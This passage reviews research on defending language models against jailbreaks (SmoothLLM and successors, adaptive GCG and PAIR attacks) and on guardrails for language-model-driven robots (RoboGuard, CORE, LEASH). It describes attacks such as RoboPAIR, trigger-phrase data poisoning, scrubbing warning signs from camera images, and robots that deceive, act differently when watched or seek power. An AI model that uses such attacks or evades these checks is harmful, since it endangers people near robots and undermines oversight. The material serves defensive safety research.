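Under the correct formula, the certificate is sensitive to how many characters SmoothLLM replaces. The average Llama 2 prompt has 168 characters, 96 of them in the suffix. Suppose k is 8. If SmoothLLM replaces 10% of the characters, or 16, then p is about 0.79 and a vote over ten copies succeeds about 99% of the time. If it replaces 5%, or 8, all eight replacements have to land in the suffix and change the character there, so p is below 0.01 and the vote almost never succeeds.

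### Tests of the assumption

No defender knows k in advance, and real attacks may not have a sharp threshold at all. Kumarappan and Mehrotra altered the prompts of GCG and PAIR attacks on 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna, and counted how many still worked. Success declined gradually as they changed more characters and then levelled off above zero. For GCG on Llama 2 with scattered replacements, the success rate after k changes was roughly

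0.292 · e^(−0.376k) + 0.013.

Six changes leave the attack with about a 4% chance of working, and on this curve no number of changes gets it below 1.3%. PAIR's success generally fell more slowly and levelled off higher, presumably because a few typos don't change what a prompt means. The original assumption is too optimistic, not overly conservative as Kumarappan and Mehrotra call it, because it treats attacks that sometimes survive as certain to fail. The certificate therefore overstates the protection.

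They replace it with the weaker assumption that the attack works with probability at most ε once at least k characters have changed. The lower bound on p is then (1 − ε) times the probability that at least k replacements land in the suffix. In their example, a company wants 95% protection against GCG and measures k = 6 for ε = 0.05. The paper suggests ten copies, although two would be enough by its formula.

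This certificate is more realistic, but it depends on ε, which the company has to estimate from tests of each combination of model, attack and type of alteration. The company can infer little from the result about attacks it hasn't tested. Kumarappan and Mehrotra also assume that the attacker does not adapt to the defence.

In August 2026, Pratap and colleagues tested SmoothLLM on attacks with no fragile suffix. They collected 100 jailbreak prompts, mostly from public sources, that work through their meaning, for example by setting up a fictional scenario, and tried the prompts on six openly available models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. The average attack success rate was 15.17% with SmoothLLM and 13.33% without it, so SmoothLLM gave no detectable protection on average. The increase of 11 successes in 600 attempts could easily be chance, and the paper reports no significance test for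 it.

Four of the six models refused all of these prompts without any defence, so the average depends mostly on the other two. With SmoothLLM, the success rate fell from 56% to 49% on Granite 4.1, a drop that was not statistically significant, and rose from 24% to 38% on Phi-4. The rise on Phi-4 has a p-value of about 0.03, which is modest evidence because Pratap and colleagues compared many pairs of models and defences without correcting for the number of comparisons.

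If the rise is real, they suspect that random typos make the model less likely to refuse. The vote may also contribute, since a model that refuses altered copies of some prompt 30% of the time would refuse only 15% of the time under a ten-copy vote.

### Successors

Character changes damage ordinary prompts but barely change an attack's meaning. Ji and colleagues therefore kept the vote but replaced the character changes with rewrites, such as paraphrases, summaries and translations. Their best version, SemanticSmooth, uses a small trained network to choose the rewrite for each prompt. On an instruction-following test, Vicuna scored 46.8% undefended, 44.2% with SemanticSmooth, and between 18.7% and 29.2% with the three kinds of SmoothLLM.

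SemanticSmooth also stopped more PAIR attacks than SmoothLLM. But a faithful paraphrase can preserve a harmful scenario. In the August 2026 audit, the average attack success rate was 16% with semantic smoothing, again slightly higher than with no defence.

Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, combine the two approaches. Their method first makes random changes to characters or words in each copy of the prompt. It then rewrites each damaged copy as normal text, so the model isn't answering gibberish. The model's answers to these copies count as votes on whether to accept the request. If the vote is to accept, the model answers the original prompt. If not, the user gets one of the refusals.

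With no defence, PAIR attacks on Vicuna succeeded 98% of the time, and the model scored 38.1% for following instructions. SmoothLLM lowered attack success to 52% and the instruction score to 19.8%. The best version of the new method lowered them to 20% and 36.7%. Ten copies took 7.7 seconds, compared with 0.7 seconds for the undefended model.

The "guaranteed" in the title is conditional. The main theorem of Lin and colleagues states that the defence succeeds with probability at least 1 − ε if

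p ≥ 1/2 + √(ln(1/ε) / (2N)).

For ten copies and 95% success, this requires p to be at least 0.89. The exact sum in the SmoothLLM certificate shows that about 0.7 is enough, so the new condition is stricter than necessary. As with SmoothLLM, someone still has to measure or assume p for any particular attack.

### Attackers who adapt

Most of these tests used attacks prepared for an undefended model. Ji and colleagues noted in 2024 that existing defences against meaning-based jailbreaks tended to fail once attackers adapted to them.

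Robey and colleagues tested SmoothLLM against attacks adapted to it. GCG cannot attack SmoothLLM directly, because it needs to calculate how a small change to the input affects the output, and random alterations followed by a vote don't allow that calculation. The researchers instead used GCG on a stand-in it could handle, then tried the resulting suffixes on SmoothLLM. These suffixes were no stronger than ordinary ones, and the researchers describe SmoothLLM as resistant to adaptive GCG attacks.

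That claim is reasonable for GCG but doesn't extend to other attacks. PAIR needs only the model's answers, so an attacker can run it directly against the defended model. When Lin and colleagues did this on Vicuna, it succeeded in 60% of attempts against SmoothLLM, up from 52% for prompts prepared in advance. The rate against their own defence rose from 20% to 22%. Ji and colleagues found that adaptive attacks on the same family of models succeeded 48% to 62% of the time against SmoothLLM, depending on the type of alteration, and 76% of the time with no defence.

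## Safeguards for robots run by language models, and his views on assurance

When a language model writes a robot's plans, a jailbreak can cause physical harm. Wojcik (2024), in *Penn Engineering Research Discovers Critical Vulnerabilities in AI-Enabled Robots*, reports that RoboPAIR, an attack by Pappas and his colleagues, jailbroke three robot systems with a 100% success rate. Pappas said language models were "just not safe enough when integrated with the physical world". In 2025 he co-wrote a paper on attacks against vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and instructions directly into movements.

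Defences such as SmoothLLM address only part of this problem. They try to stop requests that a model should always refuse, but a robot can also do harm by following a reasonable request in the wrong place. A delivery robot should stay out of a construction site, for example, while a disaster-response robot may have to enter one to reach an injured person. Pappas and his co-authors use the term contextual safety for safety that depends on the setting, and they have built two safeguards for it. RoboGuard checks a robot's plan before the robot carries it out, and CORE limits the robot's movements as it moves.

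### RoboGuard

RoboGuard is a guardrail, a component outside the planning model that can replace the model's plans. The people who deploy the robot write general rules in advance, such as "do not harm people" or "do not block emergency exits". A second language model receives these rules and the robot's map of places and objects. It works out step by step what the rules mean in those surroundings and writes them as LTL constraints. This model never receives the user's instructions, so a jailbreak in them can't reach it.

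Software then converts the constraints into an automaton that checks the plan. For example, if the map marks the door in region 5 as an emergency exit, the second model might generate the constraint "never leave a box in region 5". The automaton would then reject any plan that ends with a box there. RoboGuard replaces a rejected plan with one that satisfies the constraints and stays as close as possible to the user's request.

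The researchers tested RoboGuard on 70 harmful prompts in three environments, with GPT-4o as the planner. Unsafe plans got through 92.3% of the time without RoboGuard and 2.3% of the time with it. The rate was 5.2% against an attacker who could see everything, including the guardrail. RoboGuard also stopped harmful plans in a trial on a real robot.

The theorem guarantees that every plan RoboGuard passes on obeys the constraints that the second model inferred, but not that those constraints are right. If the model overlooks the exit in region 5, the automaton will accept a plan that blocks it. In tests, the share of unsafe plans rose from 2.3% to 12.8% when the second model wrote its constraints without reasoning step by step. The automaton enforces whatever constraints it gets, so the extra failures presumably came from worse constraints.

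In *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) group RoboGuard with other safeguards that check a robot's decisions. They point out that such checks can't guarantee physical safety during execution. Even if a plan to carry a cup to a table is acceptable, the robot may hit someone on the way. They therefore want one safeguard for plans and a separate one for motor commands.

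### CORE

CORE works at the level of motor commands and needs no map or list of specific rules in advance. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026), with Pappas as last author, describes how CORE derives rules from what the robot's camera shows.

A vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, lists the objects that matter for safety. It then uses four spatial relations (on, near, around and between) to state which areas are safe. For example, it might classify the floor as safe but the area around a wet-floor sign as unsafe. It might also rule out the gaps between traffic cones in a row, even if the robot would fit through.

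Another program finds these objects in the image, and a depth camera measures their distance. CORE records the results on a grid of squares 20 centimetres wide. A square belongs to the safe region if it was classed as safe in at least half of the observations of it. The barrier function h is the distance to the edge of that region, positive inside and negative outside. CORE then applies the barrier condition with a(h) = 0.25h, the same speed limit as for the robot driving at a wall.

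The researchers tested CORE in a simulated warehouse, hospital and residential area. In half of the 60 runs, they set a goal that would lead the robot to break a contextual rule. CORE prevented 93.3% of these violations. A version that wrote its rules before seeing the surroundings prevented only 16.6%, because generic rules covered little beyond obvious hazard signs. A filter that only avoided obstacles prevented none. CORE rarely interfered when the goal was safe, and the robot completed 96.6% of those runs.

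In both of CORE's failures on the unsafe runs, the vision-language model missed the hazard at the critical moment and identified it only when it was too late to stop the robot. The model takes 4.1 seconds on average to process an image, long enough for a robot moving at 1 metre per second to travel about 4 metres. A smaller version takes 2.2 seconds, but in a test on 100 images it identified unsafe areas correctly 67% of the time, compared with 85% for the larger one.

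CORE succeeded in 86.6% of 30 runs on a real four-legged robot, a Boston Dynamics Spot, and its success rate was the same for safe and unsafe goals. One failure came from an overly cautious rule. In the others, CORE put the boundary in the wrong place or misidentified an object.

### CORE's certificate

Ravichandran and colleagues also prove a bound on how often CORE fails. Let r be the robot's distance from the nearest unsafe area that it has not yet detected. The proof uses the quantity

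c/(r + ℓ),

where c and ℓ are positive constants. This is largest when r = 0, which means that the robot has reached the area. If the average value is at most 5% of the maximum, then r can be 0 with probability at most 5%. A result called Ville's inequality extends the argument from a single moment to the whole trip. Each new image gives CORE another chance to detect the area and so lowers the average. A slower robot takes more images per metre and gets a better bound.

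The researchers allow a total failure probability of 10%. They set aside a third of it for situations too difficult for the vision-language model to detect the hazard reliably, and show that the rest covers all other cases. They therefore certify that at least 90% of trips will be safe, "subject to our calibration".

The calibration concerns how likely a single image is to reveal an unsafe area at a given distance. With an 85% chance per image and independent errors, CORE would miss an area three times in a row 0.3% of the time. But glare that hides a sign in one image will probably hide it in the next. Ravichandran and colleagues allow for this by assuming a lower detection rate, and the certificate holds only if that rate is low enough.

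They cite the 93.3% success rate in simulation as support. That is 28 successes in 30 runs, which is compatible with a true rate of about 78% to 99%, and the runs repeat only six tasks. The calibration also uses only the vision-language model's results, while most failures on the real robot happened in the later steps that locate objects.

Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety*, note that CORE's failures on the real robot came from misunderstanding the situation or misplacing the boundary, never from failing to enforce a correct boundary. They also describe a hazard that a boundary may not capture, in which a lamp's cord has snagged on the handle of a glass pitcher. A robot that moves the lamp can drag the pitcher off the table even if its arm stays well away from the pitcher. None of CORE's four relations describes one object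 pulling another.

Stopping can also be a problem. CORE's mathematics assumes that the robot can always stand still, which is reasonable for a robot walking through a lab. But a household robot that stops while holding a pan of hot water still has to put the pan down safely.

### Pappas's views on assurance

Pappas set out the general argument for this work in April 2026, as senior author of *Beyond alignment* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2026), a paper in *Science Robotics*. It argues that robots need layered guardrails that take context into account. According to Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026), Pappas sees substantial progress in aligning chatbots, but says that "the same cannot be said for robotics". A chatbot can usually treat a request for bomb-making instructions as harmful regardless of who asks. Pappas's example for robots is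 hot water, which is fine to pour into a mug but not onto someone's hand.

The paper recommends three complementary measures. Developers should give the model clearer rules, sometimes called a constitution, and train it on data about which actions are safe in which situations. They should also put checks at several stages of the robot's software, so that one failure is less likely to compromise the whole system. RoboGuard and CORE are checks of this kind.

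Soon after the paper came out, Pappas told the news agency APE-MPE that future robots will need many layers of safety, as aeroplanes do. He wants filters on both the language of commands and their physical execution, and calls filtering physical execution new and very difficult. For example, a command to use a crosswalk may be safe in itself, but the robot still has to judge whether it is safe to cross at that moment. The interview appears in Fast Forward's *Researchers Study the Safety of AI-Powered Robots*.

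The comparison with aircraft is useful, but layered safeguards help most when they fail independently. If two safeguards each miss 10% of dangerous actions and their errors are unrelated, together they miss 1%. If both miss the same actions, the second adds nothing. RoboGuard and CORE check different things, but both get their rules from a language model, so they could miss some of the same dangerous actions.

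Barez (2026), one of Pappas's co-authors, argues in *AI robots can go rogue* for some safety layers that avoid this dependence and work even when the AI is wrong, such as zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter and a physical emergency brake. These would stop a robot from hitting someone, but not from putting a metal cup in a microwave. To avoid hazards like that, the robot needs some understanding of what it is doing, so a practical system would probably need both kinds of layer.

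Pappas calls the European Union's AI Act pioneering but says that robots will need more detailed proposals, which he doesn't specify in the interview. Barez is more critical, writing that current laws in the UK, US and EU appear completely unprepared for robots that people can trick into dangerous acts. He also wants regulators to decide who is liable when such a robot injures someone. Until they do, he expects market pressure to favour fast deployment over careful engineering.

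Pappas told APE-MPE that robots controlled by language models could cause loss of life or environmental disasters, and questioned how safe it is to turn them into products so quickly. His comments in the interview and in the Penn statements are about physical harm, and don't address human extinction or a pause in AI development.

He has not called for keeping language models out of robots either. *Grounded Generative Intelligence for Safe and Efficient Physical AI*, by Pappas, Hassani and Kumar, proposes small models that run on the robot, so that it can work in forests or disaster areas without an internet connection. It also proposes combining these models with a module that turns written safety rules into constraints on the scene around the robot. CORE's results suggest that using small models will involve a trade-off, since the smaller vision-language model was faster but missed more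 hazards.

### Hazards beyond context

Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, agree that safety depends on context but want researchers to cover more hazards. Besides contextual hazards and attacks, they list misalignment, where a robot acts against people's values even though its user means well. For example, a cleaning robot might sweep rubbish under a rug, or behave differently when people are watching. The list also includes robots that seek power, collude with one another, record people in private, or frighten people by moving unpredictably.

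RoboGuard and CORE cover only part of this list. Rules about where a robot may go don't stop it from deceiving its owner, and it isn't obvious how to write honesty as an LTL constraint.

RoboGuard could help against another attack on the list, in which poisoned training data teaches a model to drop its safety behaviour when it encounters a trigger phrase. A phrase hidden in the user's request would reach the planner but not the model that writes the constraints. CORE looks more vulnerable to a different attack on the list, in which an attacker edits warning signs out of the robot's camera images, because it infers some of its rules from those signs. Without the sign, it might well treat a wet floor as safe.

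### Tests on recent models

RoboGuard's main results are for GPT-4o, which is now well out of date. *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six much newer models in November 2026. Its benchmark, RoboRisk, has 92 simulated tasks and 13 tasks for a real robot arm. Some instructions are harmful in themselves, such as putting a phone in water. Others become dangerous because of the surroundings, such as when a laptop lies between a cup and its coaster. The remaining tasks involve sudden events, malicious notes in the scene, or facts the robot has to remember, such as a user's allergy.

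Zhu and colleagues also built a safeguard, LEASH, with three gates. One checks the task, another checks each action, and the third checks irreversible steps such as opening the gripper. At each gate, a fast model gives a safety score based on the current camera images, and LEASH blocks anything that scores too low. The table shows how often each model caused harm.

| Model | Simulation, no safeguard | Simulation, with LEASH | Real arm, no safeguard | Real arm, with LEASH |
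|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.2% | 0% | 15.4% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.5% | 1.4% | 38.5% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61.2% | 12.7% | not tested | not tested |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | not tested | not tested | 23.1% | 0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.1% | 5.8% | 15.4% | 0% |
| Grok 4.7 | not tested | not tested | 76.9% | 38.5% |

The harm rates without a safeguard range from 9% to 77%, but the 9% comes from simulation and the 77% from 13 runs on the real arm. "Harm" includes potential harm, such as carrying a knife over someone's hand. Some of the harm caused by GPT-6 Luna and Grok 4.7 came from clumsy movement rather than bad judgment about what was safe.

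Even so, the results support Pappas's point about context. The models did poorly on tasks where an ordinary request required a safer plan. GPT-6 Astra, for example, carried a cup of milk directly over a power strip. Apart from GPT-6 Luna and Grok 4.7, the researchers saw only one model obey a malicious note. But the notes were much simpler than an optimised jailbreak, so the tests are weak evidence of how well the models would resist RoboPAIR.

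LEASH lowered the harm rate for every model. In simulation, it added less than 2% to running time for the two models whose times Zhu and colleagues report. A result of zero harm in 13 runs on the real arm is still compatible with a true harm rate of up to about 20%. LEASH also gives the planner a written safety policy, and Zhu and colleagues didn't test the policy and the gates separately. In simulation, the task gate blocked about half of the harmful instructions, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol refused the rest themselves. The planner and all the gates use the same policy, so an omission in it could affect all of them. LEASH has no theorem like RoboGuard's, and nobody has yet reported results for RoboGuard or CORE on RoboRisk.

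The four models that caused no harm on the real arm with LEASH each completed 11 of the 13 tasks safely. They never completed the other two, which were moving a cleaver around a person's hand and handing someone a small knife. In many of these trials they didn't start the movement, although GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol rarely declined similar tasks in simulation.
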